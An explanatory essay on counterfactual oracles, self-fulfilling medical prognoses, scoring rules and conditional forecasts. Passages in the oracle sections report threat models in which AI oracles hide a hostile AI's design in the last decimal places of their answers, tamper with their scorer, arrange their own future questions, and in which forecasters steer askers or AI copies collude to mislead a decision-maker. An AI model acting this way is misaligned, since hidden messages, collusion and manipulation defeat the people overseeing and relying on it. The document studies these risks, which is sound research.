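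In the world where nobody reads the oracle's answer, people may notice the silence. If a coastal town gets a storm forecast every evening and one evening gets none, some residents may assume the worst and leave. The oracle's best answer describes that nervous town, not a town that never had an oracle. To learn about ordinary life without forecasts, the asker has to keep people from noticing that an answer was hidden, or replace it with something dull.

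### When other oracles are running

When an answer stays hidden, Armstrong and O'Rourke forbid the asker from asking a second oracle the same question. The first oracle could anticipate this, and would then predict a world in which people read the second oracle's answer.

It is harder to forbid when the other oracle belongs to someone else. A commenter on *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes*, a 2019 post by Wei Dai, points out that oracles with separate lotteries would learn from each other's published answers. The company with an unread profit of 6 shows how far this could go. Imagine that two rival firms each run an oracle, that each hides one forecast in ten independently, and that investors react to whichever forecast they can see. When one oracle's forecast stays hidden, the other's is usually public, so each learns to predict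 a profit shaped by the other. If a is the forecast both settle on, then

a = 0.1 × 6 + 0.9 × (4.2 + 0.6a),

which gives about 9.5. The rarer the hidden episodes, the closer a gets to 10.5, the self-consistent forecast. Two such oracles forecasting bank runs could drift together towards 10% or towards 90%, depending on where they started. The commenter's remedy is for everyone to use the same lottery, so that all the answers stay hidden together. That would restore the forecast of 6, but competing firms would have to agree to it.

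Armstrong concedes a more extreme version in *Hyperrationality and acausal trade break oracles*. An oracle gains nothing when people read its answer, but a second oracle whose answer stays hidden can gain then. Each could therefore hide the design of a hostile AI in its answer, and that AI would make the other oracle's forecast perfectly accurate. The oracles need not exchange messages if each can work out what the other will do. They could put the design in the last few decimal places of their answers, where it would hardly affect accuracy. Armstrong adds that whether they would do so depends on how they make decisions, what rewards they have and what precautions people take.

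A commenter there argues that the same thing could happen without any bargain. One oracle predicts share prices and another predicts crop yields, and each simulates a future in which it is switched off but the other isn't. If the predicted share prices encode a hostile AI that goes on to control harvests, then crop yields encoding the same AI are a correct prediction, and the share prices can be correct in the same way. The commenter proposes that each oracle assume all oracles stay silent, but each would then have to identify every other oracle. Armstrong proposes that the oracle first work out how everything else would behave if the oracle gave a fixed default answer, and then predict the result in that world. He warns that a rival could still get around this by appearing committed to the dangerous message whatever happens.

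These scenarios require extraordinarily capable oracles, but the drift from 6 to 9.5 can happen with only two simple learners and a public that listens to both. The drift is therefore the more pressing problem for anyone building such systems now.

### Someone has to live through the hidden episodes

An oracle's answers are only as good as the scoring of the answers nobody reads. Armstrong and O'Rourke give the example of asking whether a medical treatment will work. The answer is informative only if doctors give the treatment and measure the result whenever the answer stays hidden. Otherwise the automatic system has no result to compare the answer with.

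Hiding answers can do harm where forecasts matter most. A town that used a counterfactual oracle for storm warnings would have to leave some real warnings unread, and those storms would arrive without notice. The town could hide warnings less often, but then the oracle would learn more slowly. If it asked one question a day and hid one answer in a thousand, the oracle would get a score about once every three years.

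*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) proposes making the erasures only in the model that the system uses to choose its answer, so that nobody has to withhold a real warning. But the model then has to predict correctly how an uninformed town behaves, and the designers can no longer check it against real days when the answer was hidden.

### What training may produce instead

The derivation shows which answer earns the most, but it doesn't guarantee that training produces an oracle that gives that answer. Wei Dai's post restates the design in machine learning terms. The system learns by comparing its answers with the correct ones, and nothing it writes can affect the correct answers. It never stops learning, and the questions it learns from are chosen at random.

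In *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data*, Paul Christiano explains the advantage of choosing the training questions after the system has answered them. A system trained on old data may face new conditions once people start using it. If the questions are chosen afterwards, any question might be used for training, so the system can't behave well only when it will be scored. The training questions are also a random sample of the real ones, so good average performance on them should carry over to the rest.

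However, an average offers little protection against a single disastrous answer. If one answer in ten stays hidden, a message that does harm the first time someone reads it has a 90% chance of reaching people before the automatic system scores it.

Another difficulty, which Alex Turner raised in the comments, is that the automatic scorer is a physical machine, and a sufficiently capable system might find a way to tamper with it. Wei Dai distinguished a system that tries to match the correct answers from one that tries to make the scorer report a match. The two would behave identically in training unless one of them had the chance to tamper, so the designers couldn't tell from the scores which one they had trained. Dai then noticed that even the first could cheat by breaking out and changing the event it had predicted. The designers need a system that reduces its error while treating the event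 as beyond its influence, even when it isn't, and Dai called this "a rather unnatural kind of agent".

A system might also learn to care about its scores on later questions, and shape one published answer to make the next question easier. One commenter gave the extreme case of a training method that completely scrambles the system whenever it fails and otherwise leaves it alone. After a very long time, the surviving system would be one that succeeds every time, perhaps by arranging its own future questions. Evan Hubinger thought that ordinary training might also produce such a system, if a general interest in future scores is simpler to learn than an interest limited to the current question. Another participant replied that most common methods are known to settle, at least roughly, on the best reward for each question separately. Experiments by Krueger and colleagues give some support to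 both views, because whether systems made their next round easier depended on the training method.

Christiano had asked Armstrong whether the oracle needed a reward at all, and Armstrong found that it doesn't. In Armstrong's version, the system receives a record of past observations and its own past predictions, with a mark wherever a prediction stayed hidden. To get a counterfactual answer, the operator adds that mark to the end of the record, and the system predicts what comes next, much as a language model continues a text. It has no reward to increase by choosing a clever answer. The operator can also ask for a prediction without the mark. A large difference between the two predictions would show that publishing the answer matters a great deal.

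This removes the reward from the design, and with it the most obvious reason to tamper with the scorer. The system must still have learned what really follows the mark, either from past hidden episodes or from an accurate model of cause and effect, and someone still has to train the sequence predictor.

### Which questions it suits

If the answer can't affect the event, as with tomorrow's weather, what would happen if nobody read it is also what will happen, so the lottery is unnecessary. The design is worth its drawbacks when the answer can affect the event and the asker wants to know what would happen without that effect.

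Warnings are the clearest case for such an oracle. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* notes that an oracle asked to identify risks should make predictions that people then prevent from coming true. Suppose a mayor asks how many people a storm will kill if nobody hears the forecast. If the oracle answers forty, she can clear the seafront so that fewer people die. An oracle rewarded for the accuracy of its published answers would lose reward by giving her that figure. A bank regulator may likewise want to know the chance of a run if no forecast appears in the newspaper, because that figure depends more on the bank than on how readers react to a forecast. He should still think before publishing it, because a high figure could cause a panic even though the oracle has no motive to cause one.

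The design also suits questions whose answers replace work that people could have done themselves. *Results of $1,000 Oracle contest* reports that the best proposals for the counterfactual oracle were of this kind. One of Wei Dai's entries asks the oracle to predict the best posts on an AI safety research forum during some future period. If the answer stays hidden, researchers write their posts as usual and a program measures how similar the predictions were to them. If the answer is shown, researchers can read the predicted posts without having to write them. The posts are useful even though they come from a world in which nobody saw the prediction, because an argument that is sound in that world is also sound in ours.

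Another entrant proposed asking the oracle for the most useful message the asker would write a week later if the oracle stayed silent, but then saw a danger. If a hostile AI takes over during that silent week, the AI will write the message and the oracle will report it accurately. Chains of such questions could bring back a message from much further in the future. A partial safeguard that came out of the discussion is to stop using oracles for a week whenever the answer to a question that looks a week ahead is hidden.

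A counterfactual answer is of little use to someone who wants to know what will happen after she reads it. The founder's investors want to know whether the startup will succeed now that they have all seen the forecast. The man about to leap the chasm gains nothing from hearing what his chance of success would be if nobody told him anything, because that chance reflects only the confidence he already had.

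Requests for advice are also awkward, because nobody can follow advice that stays hidden. Armstrong's contest uses the example of choosing which of a million AI safety projects to fund. The asker can commit to funding two randomly chosen teams for a year whenever the answer stays hidden, and ask the oracle which team would most consistently outperform the other funded team. That turns advice into a prediction that the automatic system can score. But any particular team would be funded in only about two hidden episodes in a million, so the oracle would have to judge nearly all of the projects from other teams' results.

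## The medical prognosis that is accurate and does harm

Hospitals already use forecasts that resemble the counterfactual oracle's. A statistical model trained on old patient records learns how patients fared when doctors had no such model, so its forecast describes what would happen if nobody read it. But doctors often follow a rule based on the forecast, such as giving a treatment only to patients whose forecast is above some threshold. The model has no preferences about what happens to patients, but van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025) show in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* that using it can harm them while its measured accuracy improves.

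In one example, a medical centre gives radiotherapy to all its patients with end-stage cancer. The treatment has side effects, and experts advise using less of it, so the centre decides to reserve it for the patients likely to live longest. Researchers build a model that forecasts six-month survival from how fast the tumour is growing. Patients with fast-growing tumours die sooner, so they get low forecasts and lose the treatment. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the centre is now withholding it from the patients it would help most.

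### Twenty more deaths and a better score

Suppose there are 100 patients of each kind, and the centre now treats only those with a forecast above 50%.

| | Slow-growing tumour | Fast-growing tumour |
|---|---|---|
| Model's forecast of survival | 60% | 40% |
| Survival when everyone gets radiotherapy | 60% | 40% |
| Survival under the new rule | 60% | 20% |

The forecasts match the old records perfectly, yet the new rule kills 20 more patients.

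Hospitals most often test such models for discrimination, which is how well the forecasts separate patients who survive from those who die. The usual measure, the AUC, is the chance that a randomly chosen survivor had a higher forecast than a randomly chosen patient who died, with ties counting as half. In this example it rises from 0.60 to 0.71, because the patients with low forecasts now die more often. The average squared error (half of Brier's penalty) also falls. For patients with fast-growing tumours it drops from 0.24 to 0.20, even though their forecast is now wrong by 20 percentage points, because their deaths have become easier to predict and this outweighs the error in the forecast.

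Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove when this must happen. They assume that a hospital has two groups of patients and that the mix of patients stays the same. The hospital used to treat everyone or no one, and under a new rule it treats only the group with the higher forecast. If the forecast is of survival and the treatment never makes survival less likely in either group, the model's discrimination can't get worse. The rule does harm if it takes treatment from a group that benefited or gives it to a group that the treatment hurts. Both results hold regardless of how accurate the model was on the old records.

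Only one group's treatment changes, so a rise in the AUC means that the gap between the groups has widened. Whether this is good news depends on which group changed:

| Whom the new rule treats | Whom the hospital treated before | If the AUC rises | If the AUC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients likely to do well | Everyone | Harm | Benefit |
| Patients likely to do well | No one | Benefit | Harm |
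| Patients at high risk | Everyone | Benefit | Harm |
| Patients at high risk | No one | Harm | Benefit |

A good model can therefore appear to perform poorly once doctors act on it. Suppose a model puts one group's risk of a heart attack at 30% and another's at 10%, and doctors start giving the first group a drug that halves its risk. The model's AUC falls from 0.66 to 0.56. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes the same effect with a model that warns of dangerously low blood pressure in patients with sepsis. If doctors respond in time and prevent it, the warnings look like false alarms, and the hospital may stop using a model that was saving lives.

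### What a calibration check can find

The cancer model would fail another common test, calibration. A model is calibrated if 40% of the patients with a 40% forecast survive, and likewise for every other forecast. After the centre changes its rule, only 20% of these patients survive, so anyone who checks calibration will see that something has changed. But van Amsterdam and colleagues note that researchers assess calibration much less often than discrimination.

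The centre might also retrain the model on the new records. The model would then forecast 20% survival for patients with fast-growing tumours, the centre would still withhold radiotherapy, and 20% of those patients would survive. The forecast would be self-consistent, and its average squared error would fall further, to 0.16. The retrained model would pass both tests, but there would still be 20 extra deaths.

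Balcarcel and colleagues give an invented example of how retraining can make matters worse. A model predicts a 9% chance of survival for stem-cell transplant patients with severe lung failure. The hospital requires at least a 10% chance before it offers a machine that takes over the work of the lungs, so these patients don't get the machine, and they die. The next version of the model, trained on these deaths, predicts a 0% chance for such patients. If the machine improves in the meantime, the hospital won't find out that it could now save them.

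Van Amsterdam and colleagues also prove that a model calibrated both before and after doctors start using it has not changed the outcome it predicts. The forecast for each group is fixed, so if it equals the group's survival rate both before and after, the two rates must be the same. Either the group's treatment didn't change, or the change made no difference to survival. The retrained cancer model meets this condition because doctors using the earlier model had already stopped giving the radiotherapy.

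The paper concludes that a model calibrated both before and after it is used is useless for deciding on treatment. This is slightly overstated, because the theorem covers only the outcome that the model predicts. Suppose the centre had stopped radiotherapy for slow-growing tumours instead. Survival would have stayed at 60% and the model would have stayed calibrated, but 100 patients would have avoided the side effects of a treatment that didn't help them.

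Accuracy scores can't show whether patients are better off, so van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend a trial that gives the model to some randomly chosen doctors or wards but not others, and compares their patients' outcomes. They also note that American and European regulators' guidance on monitoring medical AI focuses on predictive performance. Balcarcel and colleagues agree that trials are the best test, but warn that a trial can take years, by which time the model may be out of date. Another option is to predict the outcome of each treatment separately.

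### The ward that treats above 70%

The cancer model was trained only to fit old records, but a forecaster who wants the best score on real patients can do more damage. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2025) describes an intensive-care unit that gives extra care to patients whose predicted chance of dying is above 70%. For one type of patient, this care cuts the death rate from 90% to 20%.

No forecast for these patients matches the death rate it leads to. If the forecaster announces a 90% risk of death, the patients get the extra care and 20% die. If she announces 20%, they don't get it and 90% die. Because the decision to give extra care changes at a forecast of 70%, a model that keeps adjusting its forecast to the latest results will never settle on one.

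| Forecast chance of death | Extra care? | Deaths per 100 patients | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | No | 90 | 0.58 |
| 70% | No | 90 | 0.13 |
| 71% | Yes | 20 | 0.42 |
| 90% | Yes | 20 | 0.65 |

The forecast with the best expected score is 70%, the highest figure that doesn't trigger the extra care. Its expected squared error is 0.13, while any forecast that triggers the care has an expected squared error of at least 0.41. Giving the 70% forecast instead of one that triggers the care leads to 70 more deaths per 100 patients.

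The more lives the extra care saves, the more she loses by triggering it. She has to forecast a high risk of death to get the patients treated, and the treatment then makes that forecast less accurate. If the death rate with extra care is q, a forecast just above 70% has an expected squared error of about 0.49 − 0.4q, which rises as q falls.

An advisor rewarded for patients' survival would announce any figure above 70%. An honest advisor would also announce a figure above 70% if the doctors had asked how likely these patients were to die without extra care, because the true answer is 90%. The unit uses the forecast to measure how much a patient needs extra care, but scores the forecaster on what happens after the patient receives it.

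### Mistakes that nobody notices

The intensive-care unit would at least notice if a forecast of 90% turned out badly wrong. King and Mertens argue that self-fulfilling predictions are especially troubling because they remove this warning. They imagine police captains who receive daily forecasts of where crime will be high, after a software bug has made the forecasts essentially random. One captain sends extra patrols to the predicted places, and the patrols record more crime there, so the forecasts look right. Another captain uses the forecasts only to share out the difficult shifts, without changing the number of officers anywhere, and finds that they don't match the crime figures. The first captain will probably trust the forecasts more next month, and if her crime figures go back into the model, its later forecasts will be distorted too.

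King and Mertens trace most such cases to what they call a process mistake: treating something as independent of your work when your work influences it. The cancer centre makes this mistake if it treats survival as a fact about the tumour alone, when survival also depends on the radiotherapy. The mistake is harder to catch when one group makes predictions and another acts on them. The statisticians can say they only predicted the deaths, and the doctors can say they only relied on the prediction, so nobody answers for the deaths. Checking forecasts against results, normally a sign of diligence, gives false reassurance here.

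The same problem can arise when everyone understands what the prediction will do. King and Mertens describe a patient in a coma whose test results suggest a poor outcome. The doctors withdraw life support in the patient's interests, and the patient dies. Nobody has made a mistake in procedure, and the decision may well be right. But the patient would have died after the withdrawal whether or not the test was correct, so the death is not evidence that the test works. *The self-fulfilling prophecy in medicine* stresses that this obstacle to learning remains even if the patient would have died anyway and the prediction changed only how the death came about.

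Doctors face this problem often, because most deaths among patients resuscitated after a cardiac arrest follow a decision to limit or withdraw treatment. Elmer, Coppler and colleagues (2025), in *Recovery Potential in Patients After Cardiac Arrest*, studied 2,391 patients who were comatose after resuscitation at one centre. Of these, 1,431 died after doctors withdrew life support, or died from organ failure or another arrest, when doctors might have held back some treatment. The researchers asked 38 experts to review these deaths and estimate each patient's chance of waking and leaving hospital alive if life support had continued. In 64% of cases, at least one expert put the chance at 1% or more, and in 16%, every expert who reviewed the case did.

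The experts' typical estimate of the chance of recovery was below 1%, and at least one expert put it at 10% or more in only 14% of cases, so these figures don't mean that 64% of the patients could have been saved. The experts had also trained in hospitals where withdrawal is common, so their own judgment may have suffered from the same lack of feedback. Elmer and colleagues calculate that the share of all patients with a good outcome could be anywhere from 26%, if none of the 1,431 could have recovered, to 86%, if all of them could, which is too wide a range to help a doctor at the bedside.

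More reassuring evidence comes from patients whose doctors kept treating them. In *Neuroprognostication after cardiac arrest in patients without withdrawal of life-sustaining therapy*, Goetze, Rémi and colleagues (2026) followed 101 patients in Germany who were still comatose three days after a cardiac arrest. All had life support for at least the first four weeks, unless they died sooner. A third had a good outcome a year later. Single warning signs in the first week were sometimes wrong. Of the patients who had their eye reflexes tested and later did well, 17% had lacked those reflexes. But none of the 16 patients with two or more warning signs by the end of the second week had a good outcome.

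With only 16 patients, the true rate of good outcomes in that group could be as high as about 20%. But Goetze and colleagues point to larger studies in South Korea and Italy, where doctors rarely or never withdrew life support, that also found no false alarms when two recommended signs agreed. They also examined 39 patients they had excluded because doctors withdrew life support early. These patients' test results were at least as bad as those of patients who did poorly under continued care. So careful prognosis can probably identify many patients who won't recover. A doctor who relied on a single early sign would sometimes be wrong, and she couldn't discover the mistake if she then withdrew life support.

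An AI system that learned from such records would also learn from its own past decisions. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* suggests giving less weight to outcomes that earlier predictions influenced, and looking for patients whom doctors treated despite a poor forecast. This would help, but it leaves less data to learn from, and those patients may differ from the ones whose doctors stopped treatment.

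### What the law asks of human doctors

Hearing a prognosis can also affect the patient. Fear of a side effect can bring on its symptoms (the nocebo effect), and bad news can lead a patient to refuse an operation she needs. A doctor who cares only about her health might then want to keep quiet, and courts have had to decide when doctors may withhold such information.

The patient in *Canterbury v. Spence* (1972) was a young man left partly paralysed after back surgery. His surgeon hadn't told him about a roughly 1% risk of paralysis, and testified that mentioning it might deter patients from surgery they needed and cause psychological reactions that could spoil its results. The federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., held that a doctor must disclose the risks that a reasonable person in the patient's position would consider significant. It allowed an exception, known as therapeutic privilege,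 when disclosure would threaten the patient's wellbeing, for example by leaving him too distraught to make a rational decision. But the court said this exception must be narrow, because otherwise it "might devour the disclosure rule itself".

The UK Supreme Court took a similar position in *Montgomery v. Lanarkshire Health Board* (2015). Nadine Montgomery, who was small and had diabetes, faced a 9–10% risk that her baby's shoulders would get stuck during birth. Her obstetrician didn't routinely mention this risk, because she thought most women would then ask for a caesarean, which she believed was not in their interests. The baby's shoulders did get stuck, and he was born with severe disabilities. The court held that the obstetrician should have told Montgomery about the risk and the option of a caesarean. A doctor may withhold information if she reasonably believes disclosing it would seriously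 harm the patient's health, but not to stop the patient from making a choice the doctor thinks unwise.

Both courts therefore let a doctor sometimes withhold the truth because hearing it would injure the patient, but not because the patient might use it to make a decision the doctor disagrees with. An outcome objective would treat these two reasons alike.

A wide exception would also weaken trust. Suppose 20 of every 100 patients who come for test results are gravely ill. If doctors always tell the truth, a patient who hears that all is well can believe it. If they hide the news from half of the gravely ill, 90 patients hear that all is well, and 10 of them, about 11%, are gravely ill. The 80 healthy patients then lose the reassurance that honest doctors could have given them. If doctors hide the news from only one of the 20, the share falls to about 1%.

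One well-meant lie may do no damage if nobody discovers it, as a doctor might argue. But a legal exception for such lies is public, so patients would learn that their doctors were allowed to lie. They would then discount good news, much as the council learned to discount the fire chief's figures.

The duty to disclose doesn't protect patients from a bad forecast that doctors sincerely believe. In *McCulloch v. Forth Valley Health Board* (2023), the UK Supreme Court held that a doctor need not mention a treatment she considers unreasonable, as long as a responsible body of medical opinion supports her. If the profession had concluded from the cancer centre's records that radiotherapy was futile for fast-growing tumours, an honest doctor could lawfully not mention it.

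## The advisor who forecasts the result of each option

The intensive-care forecaster had to give a single figure for patients whose treatment depended on that figure. The doctors could have asked her for two figures, the death rate with extra care and the death rate without it, and then decided for themselves. A conditional forecast predicts what would follow if the asker chose a given option. As Hudson explains, a forecast changes the event through what people do in response to it, so an advisor who forecasts the result of each response separately cannot change those results. The counterfactual oracle's answer is a conditional forecast for the case where nobody responds because nobody reads it.

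Conditional forecasts also leave the decision with the asker, who can weigh the possible results without explaining her values to the advisor. But she can check only the forecast for the option she chooses.

### Talking down the better option

Suppose a mayor can afford either a sea wall or an artificial dune. The wall has a 50% chance of keeping the seafront dry in the next big storm, and the dune has a 25% chance. An engineer knows these probabilities, but the mayor doesn't. She will build whichever gets the higher forecast, and she pays him by the logarithmic score, the natural logarithm of the probability he gave to the actual outcome. This rule is strictly proper. Scores are never above zero, and higher scores are better.

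Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm used these probabilities in 2010 to show what goes wrong:

| Forecast for the wall | Forecast for the dune | What the mayor builds | Engineer's expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (honest) | 25% (honest) | Wall | ln 0.5 = −0.69 |
| 20% (false) | 25% (honest) | Dune | 0.25 ln 0.25 + 0.75 ln 0.75 = −0.56 |

The engineer earns more by understating the wall's chance of working, because the dune's failure is easier to predict than the wall's result, which could go either way. The mayor then chooses the dune, which halves her chance of a dry seafront. She will never catch the lie, because nobody builds the wall and his forecast for the dune was accurate. Similarly, the intensive-care forecaster could truthfully say that 90% of patients would die without extra care and falsely say that even more would die with it.

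Changing the formula doesn't help if the new one is symmetric, meaning that it treats all outcomes alike. Under a symmetric rule, an honest forecaster expects the same score from a 25% chance as from a 75% chance. Under any strictly proper rule, the expected score for an honest forecast of 50% is lower than the average of those two, so the engineer always prefers the dune. The quadratic score, for example, gives him an expected score of 0.5 for the wall and 0.625 for the dune. Othman and Sandholm proved that no symmetric rule can make a single expert honest about the chosen option if the asker always picks the option with the best forecast.

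The mayor could use a formula that pays more when the seafront stays dry. This is easy when there are only two outcomes and one is plainly better. If the forecasts covered thousands of possible outcomes, she would have to put a value on each one, which a symmetric rule would not require.

### Letting chance make some of the decisions

One repair is to give every option some chance of being tested. Chen, Kash and colleagues (2014), in *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making*, let the asker read the forecasts and then choose at random, usually favouring the option that looks best. If she chose an option with probability φ, she pays

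score for that option's forecast ÷ φ.

Suppose the mayor builds the option with the better forecast 90% of the time and the other option 10% of the time. When she builds the less likely option, she multiplies its score by ten, which on average offsets its one-in-ten chance of being built. The engineer therefore expects the sum of his scores for both options, as though she had built and tested both, and he can't change this by influencing which is more likely. His expected total is −1.26 if he forecasts honestly and −1.48 if he says 20% for the wall.

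Chen and colleagues compare the asker to an overworked teaching assistant who has time to grade only one question on each exam. If students know that some questions are more likely to be graded, they will neglect the others. The assistant can prevent this by giving every question some chance of being graded and weighting its mark by the inverse of that chance.

To keep the engineer honest, the mayor must sometimes build the worse option. This lowers her chance of a dry seafront from the 50% she would get by always building the wall to 0.9 × 50% + 0.1 × 25%, or 47.5%. She can get as close to 50% as she likes by making the dune less likely, but the payments then become extreme. If she built the wall after giving it only a one-in-a-thousand chance, an honest engineer would score −693, whether or not the seafront flooded.

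A more serious problem is that the mayor can't rule out any option. Chen and colleagues prove that in a market with many experts, every option must have some chance of being chosen, because an expert has no reason to be accurate about an option that nobody will test. There are exceptions with a single expert, but they are too rare to be of much use. If one proposal is to demolish the harbour, she has to be prepared to demolish it. Hudson points out that people often can't commit to this. An engineer who expects her to refuse when the lottery picks demolition has no reason to forecast its result accurately. An asker may also not know the exact probabilities of her own choices, and an AI system would need an enormous amount of training data to learn from options that are almost never chosen.

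Random choice suits decisions where every option is acceptable and the asker faces many similar cases. A clinical trial that assigns patients to two reasonable treatments meets both conditions. Few towns build enough sea walls to meet the second condition.

### Paying the expert a share of the gain

Instead of paying the engineer for accuracy, the mayor could pay him £1,000 if the seafront stays dry. He would then expect £500 from the wall and £250 from the dune, so he would recommend the wall. She could follow his recommendation every time, without using a lottery.

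A fixed stake doesn't reward the advisor for saying how likely success is. Oesterheld and Conitzer show in *Decision Scoring Rules* that the mayor can learn this too by selling him shares at rising prices. Suppose each share pays £1 if the seafront stays dry, and the mayor sells the first for 1p, the second for 2p, and so on up to the hundredth for £1. If the advisor recommends the wall, each share is worth 50p to him, so he buys until the price reaches 50p. He pays £12.75 for 50 shares worth £25, an expected profit of £12.25. If he recommends the dune, he buys 25 shares and expects a profit of £3. He therefore recommends the wall, and the number of shares he buys shows the mayor how likely he thinks it is to work.

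Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that every payment rule that gets an honest recommendation in this setting amounts to giving or selling the expert shares in the asker's gain. They also prove that such a rule can reward honesty about the recommended option's expected gain, but not about any other feature of its results. If the mayor also paid the engineer for predicting exactly which streets would flood, the engineer would have a reason to recommend whatever made the flooding easy to predict. In their extreme example, an expert paid by the quadratic score always recommends a bad option that leads to one outcome for certain over the best option, which leads to any of several outcomes with equal probability.

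An asker who wants a fuller forecast can divide the work between two people. One recommends an option and gets a share of the gain. The other forecasts what will follow from that option and gets an ordinary accuracy score. *Decision Scoring Rules* includes such a case. The arrangement works because the asker will follow the recommendation whatever the forecast is, so the forecaster can't affect the choice.

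The size of the share matters when advice takes effort. An engineer who gets a tenth of the gain will do research only if it costs him less than a tenth of its worth to the town. In *Minimum-Regret Contracts for Principal-Expert Problems*, Oesterheld and Conitzer consider an asker who doesn't know what research is available or what it costs. With one expert, she limits her worst possible loss by giving him half the gain. Suppose the best research would be worth £100,000 to the town. If it costs the engineer less than £50,000, he does it and the town keeps £50,000. If it costs more, he doesn't, and the town misses a net gain of less than £50,000. Either way, the town is at most £50,000 worse off than if it could have bought the research at cost. With three experts, each gets a quarter, and the worst possible loss rises to £75,000.

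Profit shares give the expert an outcome objective instead of a truth objective, so the asker must be able to measure her gain. A company that wants profit can do this easily, but the mayor would find it harder. She might measure flood damage by insurance claims, and the engineer would then benefit from anything that discouraged residents from claiming. Hudson adds that the method can fail if the outcome changes what the asker wants or her ability to report it. The expert must also be able to bear losses, because a share can have negative value if the project goes badly.

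### Scoring experts against each other

Hudson's own repair keeps the truth objective and lets the asker choose the best option every time, but it needs at least two experts. Each expert's pay is

own score − average score of the other experts,

where every score is for the forecast about the option that the asker chose, under a symmetric, strictly proper rule. The payments add up to zero, though the asker can add a flat fee.

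Suppose the mayor consults two engineers, Ann and Ben, who both know the true chances. If they disagree about an option, she goes by the more favourable forecast. Using the logarithmic score, they can expect the following:

| What the engineers say | What she builds | Ann's pay | Ben's pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both are honest | Wall | 0 | 0 |
| Both say 20% for the wall | Dune | 0 | 0 |
| Ann says 20% for the wall, Ben is honest | Wall | −0.22 | +0.22 |
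| Both say 60% for the dune | Dune | 0 | 0 |
| Ann says 60% for the dune, Ben is honest | Dune | −0.25 | +0.25 |

Steering the mayor to the dune would raise both engineers' accuracy scores by 0.13, but each engineer is paid their own score minus the other's, so the gains cancel out. It is also not an equilibrium for both to lie to get the dune built, because Ben would gain by telling the truth. If both talk down the wall, he can gain 0.22, because the mayor will believe his more favourable forecast and build the wall. If both talk up the dune, he can gain 0.25, because Ann's exaggeration still gets the dune built and makes her forecast less accurate than his.

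The general proof follows the same two steps. Hudson first shows that every expert's expected pay is zero in any equilibrium. If some forecast made an inferior option look better than the best option is, another expert could forecast the inferior option honestly without changing the choice and expect more than zero. If some forecast made the best option look worse than it is, another expert could forecast that option honestly, get it chosen and again expect more than zero. So in every equilibrium the asker chooses the best option and all the experts forecast it honestly.

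An asker who has just heard a warning may think it reckless to trust the more favourable forecast. With two experts, she can average their forecasts instead, provided she judges options by their expected value or in a similarly consistent way. With three or more, averaging can fail because one honest expert may not outweigh several who understate how good the best option is. Hudson shows that averaging works again if experts can form groups, since all the honest experts together can expose a lie and gain by doing so.

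The experts' forecasts for the options the asker rejects may still be inaccurate, but only within limits. If Ann's forecast for a rejected option is bad enough, Ben can make that option look attractive, get it chosen and win on accuracy. An asker who wants strict honesty about several options can choose at random among those she would be willing to take. Unlike with a single expert, she doesn't have to give the harbour's demolition any chance of being chosen.

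Conditional forecasts can still influence the outcome if the options are vague. Hudson imagines a diner who asks how much she would enjoy each of several restaurants without saying what she would order. A forecaster could predict that she won't enjoy her meal at one of them, which might lead her to order something cheap there. Describing the options in more detail fixes this. The asker can search a long list of options by repeatedly splitting it in half and asking which half leads to the better result, which takes about ten comparisons for a thousand options.

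Hudson also proves that, among symmetric rules, only those that make experts compete in this way can ensure honest forecasts. A developer who trains an AI forecaster on accuracy therefore shouldn't expect honest conditional forecasts to arise by chance.

### What happened when Hudson trained forecasters this way

Hudson tested the method on small neural networks in an artificial setting with eight options and eight possible outcomes. Another network with random settings determined the true probabilities. A simulated asker with random preferences read the forecasts and usually chose the options that looked best. Hudson deliberately let the forecasters learn from how their forecasts affected the asker's choice, so they had every opportunity to become manipulative.

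Forecasters trained only for their own accuracy became manipulative, steering the asker towards predictable options. This gave them the most accurate forecasts for the option the asker chose. Their accuracy across all eight options rose at first and then fell sharply, and at that point the asker's results stopped improving. When Hudson scored each forecaster against a copy of itself or a slightly altered version, accuracy rose both for the chosen option and across all eight, and the asker's results kept improving.

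A second experiment started with forecasters that had already learned to steer. Scoring them against altered versions of themselves reduced steering faster and more completely than training them where steering was impossible. Scoring them against exact copies worked no better than that training. Hudson suggests that small differences between the forecasts help because they give the more accurate forecaster an incentive to get its option chosen.

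These results held when Hudson changed the scoring formula, the number of forecasters and how the asker combined their forecasts. They show that ordinary training can reach the honest equilibrium in a simple case. However, the asker was a formula with fixed preferences, and a forecaster has many more ways to persuade a human.

### Experts who share a mistake or a motive

Hudson's proof assumes that all the experts know the true probabilities. Suppose Ben knows nothing and says 50% for everything, and the mayor averages the two forecasts. Ben's score is −0.69 whatever happens, so subtracting it no longer cancels Ann's gain from steering the mayor's choice. If Ann is honest, the mayor builds the wall and her pay is zero. If she says 20% for the wall, the wall's average forecast falls to 35%, below the dune's 37.5%, so the mayor builds the dune and Ann's expected pay is 0.13. Hudson leaves the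 case of experts with different information as an open problem.

A shared mistake is harder to notice, because competition exposes an error only if some expert doesn't share it. If both engineers believe the wall has a 20% chance of working, the mayor builds the dune, both get zero, and neither knows they could have profited by disagreeing. Using two copies of one AI model is the easiest way to get experts with the same information, but the copies will also have the same blind spots.

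The copies might also have the same motive. If Ann and Ben both own land behind the dune, they can agree to make the wall sound worse than they think it is, and each will still be paid exactly what they would have earned by being honest. The mayor's only protection is the 0.22 that either could gain by breaking the agreement. That may be enough to tempt one of two rival engineers, but two copies of a system that cared more about the dune than about its score would have no reason to break it. Hudson's scheme removes the stake in the decision that paying for accuracy creates, but not any stake the experts already have.

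### Markets that put a price on each option

In 1999, the economist Robin Hanson proposed getting conditional forecasts from a crowd. In a decision market, the asker opens a separate market for each option, where people trade on what will happen if she chooses it. She picks the option with the best forecast, settles the trades in that market and cancels the trades in the others. Hanson has also proposed a form of government called futarchy, in which voters choose a measure of national welfare and the government uses decision markets to choose the policies expected to raise it.

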